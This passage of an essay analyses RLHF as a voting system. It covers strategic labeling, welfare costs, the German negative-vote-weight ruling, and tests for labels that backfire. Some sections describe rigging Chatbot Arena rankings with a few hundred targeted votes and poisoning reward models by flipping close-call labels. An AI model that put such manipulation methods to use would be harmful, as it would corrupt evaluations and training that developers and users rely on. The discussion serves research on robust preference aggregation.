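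$$\theta\cdot\psi,\qquad \psi=\mathbb E_z\big[\alpha_z\,(p_z-\tfrac12)\big].$$

The vector $\psi$, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call the *impact*, therefore determines how the system affects everyone's welfare. They prove that one linear model can match the impact of any of these voting rules, either exactly or arbitrarily closely.

Pooled RLHF turns out to be close to such a rule. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels that favor the first option in decision $z$, and $\hat\theta$ the fitted weights. At the best fit the slope of the loss is zero, so

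$$\mathbb E_z\big[\alpha_z\,\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\hat\theta)\big]=\mathbb E_z\big[\alpha_z\,\mu_z\big].$$

The left side describes the model's choices, and the right side describes the labelers' choices. If each decision is as common in use as in training, each person gets the same welfare from the model as from a system that answers each question by copying a randomly drawn label. When labelers always mark the option they prefer, this amounts to a vote on each decision, and RLHF is strategyproof. If each labeler's share of the labels is also the same for every decision, it is a random dictatorship.

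The result changes when labels also reflect how strong a preference is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who values one option 0.4 more than another picks it only 60% of the time. Picking it every time would shift the pooled labels further in their favor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in this setting a labeler always gains by answering as if all their preferences were stronger, so RLHF is not strategyproof. Whether such answers are dishonest depends on the definition. Kleine Buening and colleagues would call them lies because they don't follow the labeler's true probabilities, but each label still matches the labeler's preference.

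This result can hold even though one plainly false label raised the labeler's favorite from 19% to 50% in the first example. The labels and fitted scores can be identical in both cases, but the model uses them differently. Suppose a system draws random pairs from $a$, $b$ and $c$ and uses their scores to settle each pair with Bradley–Terry probabilities. At the best fit, implied wins match actual wins, so the system picks $a$ 40% of the time, $b$ 43% and $c$ 17%, as in the truthful lottery. The lie "$c$ over $b$" moves three percentage points from $b$ to $c$, which leaves the liar worse off. A policy with a small $\beta$ instead weighs all three responses at once and magnifies the gap between the top two, so the lie helps the liar again. The favorable result therefore applies better to a model that judges between two given options than to a chatbot that developers train to score highly among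 countless possible answers.

| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Wojtowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Chooses among any number of responses | Settles separate decisions between two options |
| What a labeler can misreport | Weights, including their size | The preferred side of each decision |
| How reports are combined | Separate estimates, then a total or a median | A vote on each decision, or one pooled fit |
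| What the positive result needs | A box of reachable features and enough labels | Labels without intensity, and the same mix of decisions in training and use |

### What truthfulness costs on real preferences

Votes that don't record how strongly people feel can also lead to poor decisions. Suppose one person gains 10 if the system chooses $x$ over $y$, and nine people gain 1 each if it chooses $y$. Total welfare is higher with $x$, but majority rule chooses $y$, and random dictatorship chooses it 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimal welfare.

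They also measured the loss on four sets of real choices, after fitting linear weights to each participant's answers. The *majority margin* is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a decision.

| What people compared | Majority margin | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Responses from language models | 0.60 | 26.0% |
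| Recipients of donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Outcomes of trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss is relative to the policy with the highest total welfare, and both are measured as improvements over coin flips. It is smaller where people agree more. The data on language models come from 2,387 annotators. With that many people, a worst case of $1/k$ would be 0.04% of the optimum, but the random dictatorship reached 74%. The two percentages have different baselines, but the difference is large enough to show that these preferences are far from the worst case. Some annotators still ended up worse off than with coin flips under the random dictatorship, under RLHF and even under the policy with the highest total welfare.

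Part of the loss probably comes from using a lottery, not from requiring truthfulness. If 80% of people want $x$ and 20% want $y$, all equally strongly, a random dictatorship picks $x$ 80% of the time and loses 40% of the possible improvement over a coin flip. Majority rule is also strategyproof and would lose nothing, but Wojtowicz and colleagues don't include it in their comparison. The figures also depend on how the fit measures strength of preference. Under Bradley–Terry, a person who answers more consistently gets larger weights and so counts as caring more.

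### Payments and reweighting

Payments can make honesty worthwhile while keeping the policy with the highest total welfare. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs* (Soumalias and colleagues, 2024) both take this approach. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, such work often extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which chooses the outcome with the highest total reported welfare and charges each participant for the loss that their participation causes the others.

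In the example with two labelers, the first could lie to get $b$ and raise their reward from ½ to ¾. The second labeler would get ½ from $a$, their favorite, but nothing from $b$. The mechanism would therefore charge the first labeler ½ if it chose $b$ and nothing if it chose $a$, so the charge for lying would exceed the ¼ gain in reward. More generally, a participant's reward minus the charge equals everyone's total reward minus an amount that the participant can't influence. Participants therefore want the mechanism to maximize the true total, and an honest report lets it do so.

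This requires a common scale for money and reward, a developer who can charge participants, and a training process that finds the best policy for the reported rewards. These conditions are easier to meet in online advertising, the application Soumalias and colleagues consider, because advertisers already pay for influence over what people see. Labelers usually receive money rather than pay it, and Kleine Buening and colleagues view payment schemes as often impractical.

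In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan (2024) use influence instead of money to encourage truthful feedback. As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it, labelers give feedback in sequence, and the system combines it in a weighted average. Over time, the system identifies the most accurate labeler and adjusts the weights so that labelers gain influence by being truthful. The method assumes that labelers want to influence the system's estimate of preferences, but Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people care about what the final policy does. Reweighting by accuracy also requires a standard of accuracy, which exists for questions of fact. If labelers disagree because their values differ, the same adjustment could reduce the influence of honest people with unusual preferences.

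## Whether labelers can and do act on these incentives

Few labelers resemble the one assumed in the theorems on strategyproofness, who knows everyone else's reports and cares only about the resulting policy. A false label makes sense for a labeler only if they have a stake in how the model behaves, can change that behavior, and know which answer would change it in their favor.

How far people meet these conditions depends on how they came to give feedback. Contract labelers are paid to compare responses. Users rate responses while using a product, and developers may train on the ratings. Some organizations invite members of the public to say how a model should behave. The table gives a rough assessment of each group.

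| | Contract labelers | Users | Invited members of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in the model's behavior | Often weak, since pay matters more | Real, since they use the model | Often their reason for taking part |
| Influence of one person | Sizable if few people do the labeling | Tiny, unless many act together | Sizable in a small panel |
| Knowledge of which lie would help | Little, since they rarely see other people's labels | Rough beliefs from using the product | Depends on what the organizers explain |

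### What contract labelers work for

A contract labeler may never use the finished model, but their income can depend on how the developer judges their labels. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI filtered workers by agreement, while Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did not. The Anthropic team let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and banned only a few whose work was very poor. At DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues asked whether a response broke a specific rule, such as a ban on financial advice. Such a question leaves less room for personal taste, and a false answer is easier to catch.

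Screening for agreement discourages lies meant to steer the model, but it encourages labelers with unusual preferences to misreport them, because the safest answer is the one they expect from everyone else. When the ten labelers from the first section all answer honestly, $b$ comes first with 13 wins to $a$'s 12. If each of them instead reports the majority's choice on every pair, $a$ wins all 20 of its comparisons and $b$ wins only 10, so the top response changes even though nobody was trying to influence the model.

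In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants learned a formula for comparing two stretches of behavior before giving their preferences. An honest label in that experiment is one that applies the formula correctly, which may have little to do with what the labeler wants a model to do.

Paid workers also have a reason to save effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people checking AI-suggested labels and found a weak tendency to report too few errors, which meant less work. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The task had objectively correct answers, so the result may not apply to preferences.

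### How much one label can change

One label matters less as the pool grows. Suppose two responses have split 100 comparisons evenly, and neither has been compared with anything else. One more win for either response puts its score 0.02 above the other's. With $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference model, the trained model is then 22% more likely to produce the winner than the loser. After 10,000 evenly split comparisons, one more win makes the winner only 0.2% more likely. The share of labels that one person supplies also varies widely. If forty contractors divide the work equally, each supplies 2.5% of the labels, while if a million users give one rating apiece, each supplies 0.0001%.

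A near tie can still depend on a handful of labels. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested this on several public leaderboards. On one, Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous language models, and the site ranks the models by Bradley–Terry score. Huang and colleagues used a fast approximation to find the most influential votes, removed them, and refitted the scores to confirm that the top model had changed.

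| Data | Comparisons removed to change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web programming) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench (80 designed questions, expert judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

These counts are upper limits, because the search can miss a smaller set that would also work. In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one of the two leading models (both versions of GPT-4) lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the most influence on a Bradley–Terry fit.

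A vote can also change the rank of a model that was not in the comparison, as in the participation example with four responses, where a label on $A$ and $B$ pushed $L$ past $F$. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this effect offline with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. A few hundred added votes could raise a chosen model's rank, even though most of them compared two other models. Voting only on pairs that included the chosen model was much less efficient, and gaining a single rank could take more than 10,000 interactions. The efficient method requires a voter who can tell which models wrote the anonymous answers. Some people have a reason to try, because a high rank is good publicity for a model's developer.

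A leaderboard, however, is a poor guide to a labeler's influence on a reward model. It gives each of about a hundred models its own score, based on thousands of votes, and reports only their order. When the top two are almost tied, a very small change in the scores reverses them. In a policy, two responses with almost equal scores have almost equal probabilities, provided the reference model gives them equal probability and $\beta$ is not tiny, so reversing their order changes little. A reward model also scores all responses with shared parameters instead of giving each response its own free score. Finally, Huang and colleagues chose which votes to remove after seeing all of them, whereas a labeler answers whichever pair comes up.

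Experiments on reward models suggest that scattered false labels do limited damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on Anthropic's public preference data after reversing randomly chosen labels. The *margin*, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses, fell by half when about 16% of the labels were false for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion. This is consistent with the leaderboard results, because halving an average gap takes far more false labels than reversing one near tie, and Wu picked the labels at random.

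It also mattered a lot in Wu's experiments which labels were reversed. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. In the smaller model, the first change reversed 40% of the model's preferences and the second reversed 23%. A group that lied only on close calls could therefore do much more harm than its share of the labels suggests. The developer might not notice, since reversing 10% of labels at random lowered the usual accuracy measure by less than one percentage point.

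Researchers can also estimate the effect of a single label without retraining the model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. An influence function uses the same inverse Hessian as the local monotonicity results to estimate how the fitted parameters would shift if one label counted slightly more, and then how that shift would change a chosen quantity, in this case the loss on a trusted set of labels. In the main tests, the researchers planted labels that favored long or flattering answers, and influence scores identified the planted labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detection did.

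They then used the method to flag 100 labels in the original data, and human reviewers judged 47 of them to be wrong. The reviewers' disagreement does not prove that those labels were dishonest or careless, since some could be honest reports of unusual preferences. The study also measured how labels affected the model's accuracy, but not whether they served the labelers' own interests.

### Knowing which way to lie

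A false label can backfire as badly as an honest one. In the strategyproofness example, a labeler who ranked the responses $a,b,c$ benefited from falsely reporting "$c$ over $b$" because $b$ was the main rival to $a$.

Now suppose that five of the other nine labelers rank the responses $c,a,b$ and four rank them $a,c,b$. If everyone reports all three pairs honestly, a policy with $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference model produces $a$ 86% of the time. With the same lie, it produces $a$ only 50% of the time and $c$, the liar's last choice, the other 50%. So to benefit from lying, the labeler has to know which response is the serious rival. Contract labelers rarely have that information, and someone who rates a single answer in a chat has even less.

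Exaggeration requires no such knowledge, because in the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, a labeler always gains by marking their preferred option more consistently. In practice, this manipulation may amount to careful labeling. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that pooled training approaches a strategyproof rule exponentially fast as people's choices become more consistent.

Invited members of the public may come closest to meeting all three conditions. They have a stake in the outcome, each has some influence if the panel is small, and organizers who want the process to be transparent may explain how they will combine the answers. If participants also see interim results, they learn which options are nearly tied. This openness has other advantages, but it gives participants some of the information that the theorems assume they have.

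### When people know an AI will learn from them

Experiments show that people change their behavior when they believe it will train an AI system. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, some from an AI and some from other people. One group learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

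That group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did. The difference was about 0.36 standard deviations, based on the reported test statistic and the 213 people in the analysis. A second experiment, with 335 people, added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group rejected low offers about as often as people who trained the AI for themselves. The two groups differed from the control group by about 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations.

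So people may try to shape a system even if they will never use it, and a contract labeler's lack of personal stake is therefore less reassuring. But the cost to participants was very small. They received 5% of what they earned in a single round, so turning down a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, and feeling watched could explain part of the effect. Treiman and colleagues didn't say how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what a rejection would teach it.

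Two later papers make deliberate strategy look less likely. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same basic result. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from WashU, the researchers' university. People who had trained the AI kept rejecting low offers in a later session, even though they knew their choices would no longer train anything. This looks more like a habit than a plan to influence a model.

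In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own offers. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them. But across three experiments, participants tended to reject unfair offers. The strategyproofness theorems assume that people pursue the best result for themselves, which these participants tended not to do even when it was easy.

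Recommendation systems provide stronger evidence that people act with future results in mind. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a custom music player and varied what they were told about its algorithm without changing the algorithm. Participants who believed that it mainly tracked "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those who believed that it tracked listening time. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also used the buttons 3.6 more times than people who didn't.

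These results show that people respond to beliefs about how a system learns, but they don't show that people lie to it. Someone who presses "like" more often may be reporting more of their honest opinions. If participants were acting purely on incentives, the description of the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did.

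Their survey is closer to the failures of participation described earlier. Nearly half the participants said they adapt their behavior to influence real platforms, and some said they ignore content they like because they don't want too much of it later. For this second group, an honest "like" would bring a worse result than silence. But a recommender learns mainly about one person and soon shows that person the result. Someone who labels data for a shared model has less influence and may never find out how their answers affected it.

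Groups can make up for the small influence of each member. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. As Treiman and colleagues recount, users deliberately taught it racist and sexist language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. These users knew what kind of messages would change Tay in the way they wanted, and they saw the results immediately. Labelers get much slower feedback when developers train a reward model on a fixed batch of labels, and developers can inspect the batch before using it.

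### Error as a rival explanation

Many labels may express neither an honest preference nor a strategy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot or give one without having any opinion. They compared pairs of scores that the same person gave to very similar material. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of model responses, and in 36% of pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are.

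One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to explain as strategy. Among 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 to the lack of any real opinion and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so these numbers don't show how common meaningless labels are overall. They also accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

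Wu's study found something similar for comparisons. Fifty people recruited online chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and many justified the swapped response. Some explanations still matched the original choice, so people had not always forgotten what they preferred. But a labeler who doesn't notice that an answer has been reversed is probably not planning answers to steer a model. Participants had little reason to care about the outcome, though, and people with a real stake might pay closer attention.

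Lies that serve a shared aim add up in a large pool, where random errors would partly cancel out. But errors can also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it in advance. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a labeler's state during the work also distort labels systematically.

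On current evidence, error probably affects ordinary paid labeling more than strategy does. Researchers have found inconsistency in real preference data, while the evidence for strategy comes from games, a music player and simulated votes. Paid labelers could still be acting strategically, because a test for inconsistency would miss a consistent lie. A direct experiment would tell randomly chosen labelers that their answers will train a model they will use, and would vary what they learn about other people's answers. If their labels changed in the direction that helped them, carelessness alone could not explain the change.

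An honest label can backfire without any strategic behavior. Participation can fail for a labeler who has never thought about how training works, and the labeler may never find out. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often this happens in a deployed model. An and Du list robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems, but a model could fail honest labelers even if nobody tries to manipulate it.

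Influence functions could provide a first estimate. Researchers would calculate how each label changes the labeler's expected utility from the policy, instead of how it changes the loss on a trusted set of labels. They would need to know who gave each label and what that person thinks of responses outside the pairs they judged, which preference datasets rarely record. They would also have to ask some questions twice to check whether the labeler has a stable preference, because a label can only be honest if there is a preference behind it.

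## What the failures mean for the legitimacy of trained models

A labeler who never learns that an honest answer backfired may still have a complaint about the process. In July 2008, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a similar complaint from voters and struck down an electoral rule under which a party could lose seats by gaining votes.

### Negative voting weight in Germany

In elections to the German Bundestag, people cast one vote for a candidate in their constituency and a second vote for a party's list in their state. Lübbert (2009), in *Negative Stimmgewichte und die Reform des Bundestags-Wahlrechts*, a briefing from the parliament's research service, explains how the old law turned these votes into seats. Second votes determined each party's national total of seats, which was then divided among the party's state lists in proportion to their second votes. The constituency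 seats a party won in a state counted toward its share there, but if it won more than that share, it kept the extra seats, called overhang seats.

Suppose a party gets one seat per 10,000 second votes, rounded, and has won five constituencies in state S and none in state N. With 42,000 second votes in S and 54,000 in N, it is entitled to ten seats, four in S and six in N. But it keeps all five constituency seats in S, so it ends up with eleven. With 4,000 more second votes in S, it would still be entitled to ten seats, but they would be split five and five. It would still have five seats in S but one fewer in N, so the extra votes would reduce its total from eleven to ten.

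This happened in public in Germany's 2005 federal election. According to Der Spiegel's *Der Charme des Partykillers* (2008), a candidate in Dresden died shortly before the election, so one constituency voted two weeks late, after the other results had come out. The Christian Democrats (CDU) already had three overhang seats in Saxony, Dresden's state. Pehle (2008), in *Die Bundestagswahlen von 2005 und 2009*, reports that more than 41,225 second votes in the Dresden constituency would have lost the party a seat in another state. The party had won about 50,000 in the constituency in 2002. CDU supporters were therefore told to give their second votes to other parties, and the CDU won the constituency but received only 38,208 second votes. Strategyproofness assumes that voters know all the other ballots, and the voters in Dresden came close to that.

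Pehle notes that the constitutional lawyer Hans Meyer had already described the effect in 1994 and raised it in a 1997 case about overhang seats, but the judges did not address it in their reasoning.

In 2008 Germany's constitutional court ruled against an electoral rule under which a vote could hurt the party it was cast for. The court's press release, *Provisions of the Federal Electoral Act...* (2008), gives its reasons. Equal elections require that every vote be able to help the party it supports. A vote may have no effect, as many do under majority voting, but it must not carry a chance of harming that party as well as a chance of helping it. The rule also violated the principle of direct elections, because voters could not tell whether their vote would help their party or cause one of its candidates to lose. The court found no compelling reason for the defect, since Germany could balance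 its states' interests, and combine proportional seats with constituency members, without it.

The court nevertheless let the 2005 election stand because the error affected only a few seats and an immediate new election would have taken place under the same unconstitutional law. Parliament had until June 30, 2011 to fix the law but missed the deadline. Robbe and Wahlen explain in *Negatives Stimmgewicht* that the court voided essential parts of the electoral law in July 2012, which left Germany without a valid one. According to Behnke's *Die Lösung des Problems des negativen Stimmgewichts als notwendige Nebenbedingung zukünftiger Reformen*, parliament's new law dates from May 2013.

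### From voters to labelers

The court was interpreting the rights of citizens who choose a parliament, and labelers have no such rights. But its reasoning suggests an argument about training:

1. A developer claims authority for a model's behavior because people's preferences shaped it.
2. That claim requires an honest report to count in the direction its author intended.
3. Some training methods do not guarantee this.

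The conclusion is that a developer who uses one of these methods has a weaker claim to authority.

Ordinary labeling rarely satisfies the first premise. Developers hire contractors, tell them what to look for and are responsible for the model they release. Each label is evidence about quality, like a product tester's rating. When a label backfires, the inference behind the result may be sound, as when a score based on few comparisons moves more than one based on many. A contractor can't object to that as a voter could. But a developer who treats labels purely as evidence cannot also present them as public consent to the model.

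Some developers do want public input to give their decisions more authority. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes a survey of about 1,000 people, names greater legitimacy as a key goal and states that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. The first premise fits projects like this much better than it fits contract labeling.

The strength of the second premise depends on what "the direction its author intended" means. If it means monotonicity, a label must not hurt the response it favors. This is close to the German court's standard, and Bradley–Terry training with free scores meets it. If it means participation, submitting a label must not leave the labeler worse off than submitting no label. That is too strict as an absolute condition, because by Moulin's theorem it would disqualify every Condorcet-consistent rule once there are enough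 voters and options. Requiring strategyproofness would rule out nearly every single-winner rule except dictatorship.

A more reasonable version requires monotonicity but lets developers give up participation if they have a good reason. Respect for majorities could be such a reason, but it can't justify standard Bradley–Terry training, which doesn't always rank the Condorcet winner first. Defenders of this training have to point to other benefits, such as the ability to learn from sparse comparisons.

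Researchers differ on how much weight such axioms deserve. According to Dai and Fleisig, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) propose evaluating RLHF by axioms, especially ones about voter behavior. Dai and Fleisig see axioms as one useful approach among several and argue that which properties are worth having depends on the decision. They also reject the idea that impossibility results such as Arrow's make direct public input untenable.

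The third premise is mathematical, and the counterexamples with shared features, partial ballots and majority cycles prove it. But a method that does not guarantee something may still deliver it almost every time.

### Rare failures and good results

Many electoral systems are accepted despite rare paradoxes. Alaska kept the result of its 2022 special election, although 6,000 voters would have got a result they preferred by staying home. The German ruling also leaves some room to defend a system whose paradoxes are rare. The Federal Constitutional Court objected to a system that produces the paradox "in typical constellations", and it found that the effect was not a rare exception when overhang seats arose, as 16 did in 2005. In Hamburg, the Social Democrats could have gained a seat by receiving about 19,500 fewer second votes.

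We don't know whether backfiring labels are typical in this sense. The drop in refusals after safety training with direct preference optimization shows that failures can be large, but it covers only one method on one kind of data, so we can't infer a general rate from it.

How much these failures matter depends on how often they happen. Suppose a label hurts the preferred response with probability $q$ and otherwise helps it by the same amount. The label's average influence is then $1-2q$ times what it would be if it always helped. At $q=1\%$, the label keeps 98% of its influence, and many people might accept that risk for a method that learns well. At $q=30\%$, it keeps only 40%.

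However, the average may not show who bears the risk. If 1% of all labels backfire, and all of them come from a group that supplies 2% of the labels, then half of that group's labels backfire and its average influence is zero. This could happen to people with unusual tastes. The pairs they receive may seldom include their favorite responses, so most of their labels would raise one rival of a favorite over another.

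Unpredictability is a weaker defense than rarity. Failures that are hard to predict are harder to exploit, but they still harm the people they affect. Most German voters in 2005 could not predict the effect of their vote, and the court counted that uncertainty against the rule.

Another reply to the argument is that results matter more than procedure. Social choice theorists can measure results by *distortion*. Dai and Fleisig define it as the worst-case gap in total utility between the best option and the one a rule chooses, over all utilities that fit the ballots. On this view, a developer could accept some backfires in exchange for lower distortion.

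This reply is persuasive when people agree on what a good answer is, as they do about arithmetic. When their values differ, measuring the total requires knowing how strongly each person feels, which two-way labels don't record. Even then, a good result shows that the developer made good choices, not that the public made them.

The German court treated these questions separately. Pehle points out that without the 16 overhang seats, the majorities in parliament and the pressure to form a grand coalition would have been the same. The rule was still unconstitutional, but the parliament stayed in office. Similarly, a developer who discovers that labels backfire could keep a useful model in service and repair the method before training the next one. Retraining immediately with the same method could reproduce the defect.

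### Exercises that invite the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how Anthropic explicitly set out to align a model with public input. Anthropic used Polis, an online platform where participants vote on short statements, to gather people's views. It turned those views into a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language, and trained a model to follow it.

Voting on statements one at a time removes some of the problems with comparisons. If organizers choose statements by their share of agreement, one more "agree" changes a statement's share from $a/n$ to $(a+1)/(n+1)$, which is never lower. But this guarantee does not extend to training, because the model still uses the same parameters for all its responses. Training on a widely supported principle can therefore change the model's behavior in ways the principle's supporters did not want.

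In OpenAI's survey, described in *Collective alignment*, each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. A researcher and an automated process then proposed changes to the Spec where the two sets of rankings differed, and internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

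No formula links a participant's ranking to the final text, so the axioms apply only to parts of this process. A report could still backfire if it is misread. Someone might rank a blunt answer first because it is accurate, and the reviewers might infer a principle favoring bluntness that this person would reject. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants, and that a process with many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy.

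A follow-up with explicit formulas is easier to test. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, use data from the same survey, in which participants also rated criteria for a good response from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). If $n$ people give a criterion an average rating of $m$, its weight is

$$w=m\,n^{1/4}.$$

Suppose ten people give a criterion an average rating of 8, so its weight is 14.2. An eleventh participant also wants models to follow it, but cares less and honestly rates it +2. The average falls to 7.45 and the weight to 13.6. Any rating below about 5.9 would have lowered the weight. When many people have rated a criterion, a new positive rating lowers its weight if it is less than about three quarters of the current average.

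The final score divides by the highest achievable total, so the criterion's weight matters only relative to the others. Participants could also write their own criteria, which nobody else rated. The eleventh participant's +2 doesn't change the weights of criteria that other people wrote, so the criterion this participant supports loses weight relative to them.

One can defend the formula by reading +2 as a request for less emphasis than the criterion currently gets. Adding up the ratings instead would make every positive rating help its criterion, but it would also favor widely rated criteria much more strongly. If 17 people rate one criterion and one person rates another, with the same average rating, the fourth root gives the first about twice the weight of the second. A sum would give it 17 times the weight, leaving the criteria that individuals wrote themselves with very little influence.

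When Hitzig and colleagues check their weighted scores against people's choices, they combine full rankings by averaging each response's position. This is the Borda count on complete ballots, so adding an honest ranking cannot replace the winner with a response that the participant likes less. The weighted scores do not give honest participants this protection. Hitzig and colleagues present those scores as a diagnostic tool, and they released the raw data partly so that others could try different ways of combining the ratings.

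OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still lists collective alignment among the company's investments in public feedback, but employees from across the company approve the final changes to the Spec. This makes the exercise closer to a consultation than a vote. Participants can't expect their reports to decide the result, but they can expect an honest account of what the company did with those reports.

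### What participants could ask for

Participants could first ask what the voting rule is. Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* proposes that developers publish it in the model card, a short document that accompanies a released model. Mishra argues that without it, auditors can't tell why two developers with similar labelers ended up with different models. In 2023, OpenAI's system cards did not report a voting rule. A useful account would include how the developer chose the pairs, how many reports each pair received, and when staff could override the result, since participants would learn little from the name of a loss function.

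Openness could also help people manipulate the result. Tactical voting was easy in Dresden because everyone could see the other constituencies' results, whereas the German electoral law had already been public for decades. Organizers could therefore publish the rule in advance and hold back interim results until all the reports are in.

A developer could also test for backfire before release. Testing the step that combines the reports takes little computation when participants have ranked the same responses. The developer removes one person's reports, recalculates the result and checks whether that person ranked the new winner above the original one. Repeating this for everyone gives the share of participants who would have done better by not taking part, and comparing groups shows whether the harm falls mostly on certain groups.

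Testing the trained model is harder, because removing someone's reports exactly requires a second training run. Developers could instead remove the reports of a whole group with similar preferences, or use influence functions to find the cases worth retraining for. They could also show participants how the finished model behaves and ask whether it reflects what they meant. OpenAI observes that finding out for certain would require going back to people with the proposed change and its effects on the model.

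The right to withdraw labels would address participation failures most directly, since in those cases a person would have been better off not answering. But if people could withdraw individual labels, they could do so selectively to gain an advantage. In the earlier example with ten labelers, withdrawing a single inconvenient label would make a labeler's favorite more likely, while withdrawing all three would make it much less likely. An all-or-nothing right would therefore protect people from harm without allowing selective withdrawal.

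The right to withdraw labels has practical limits. Deleting a label from a dataset does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it, so the developer would have to retrain the model or wait for the next version. One person's withdrawal can also change whether another gains by withdrawing. Contractors, who sold their labels, have a weaker claim to this right than invited members of the public. The right is of little use without the tests, because people rarely have any other way to find out that their answers worked against them.
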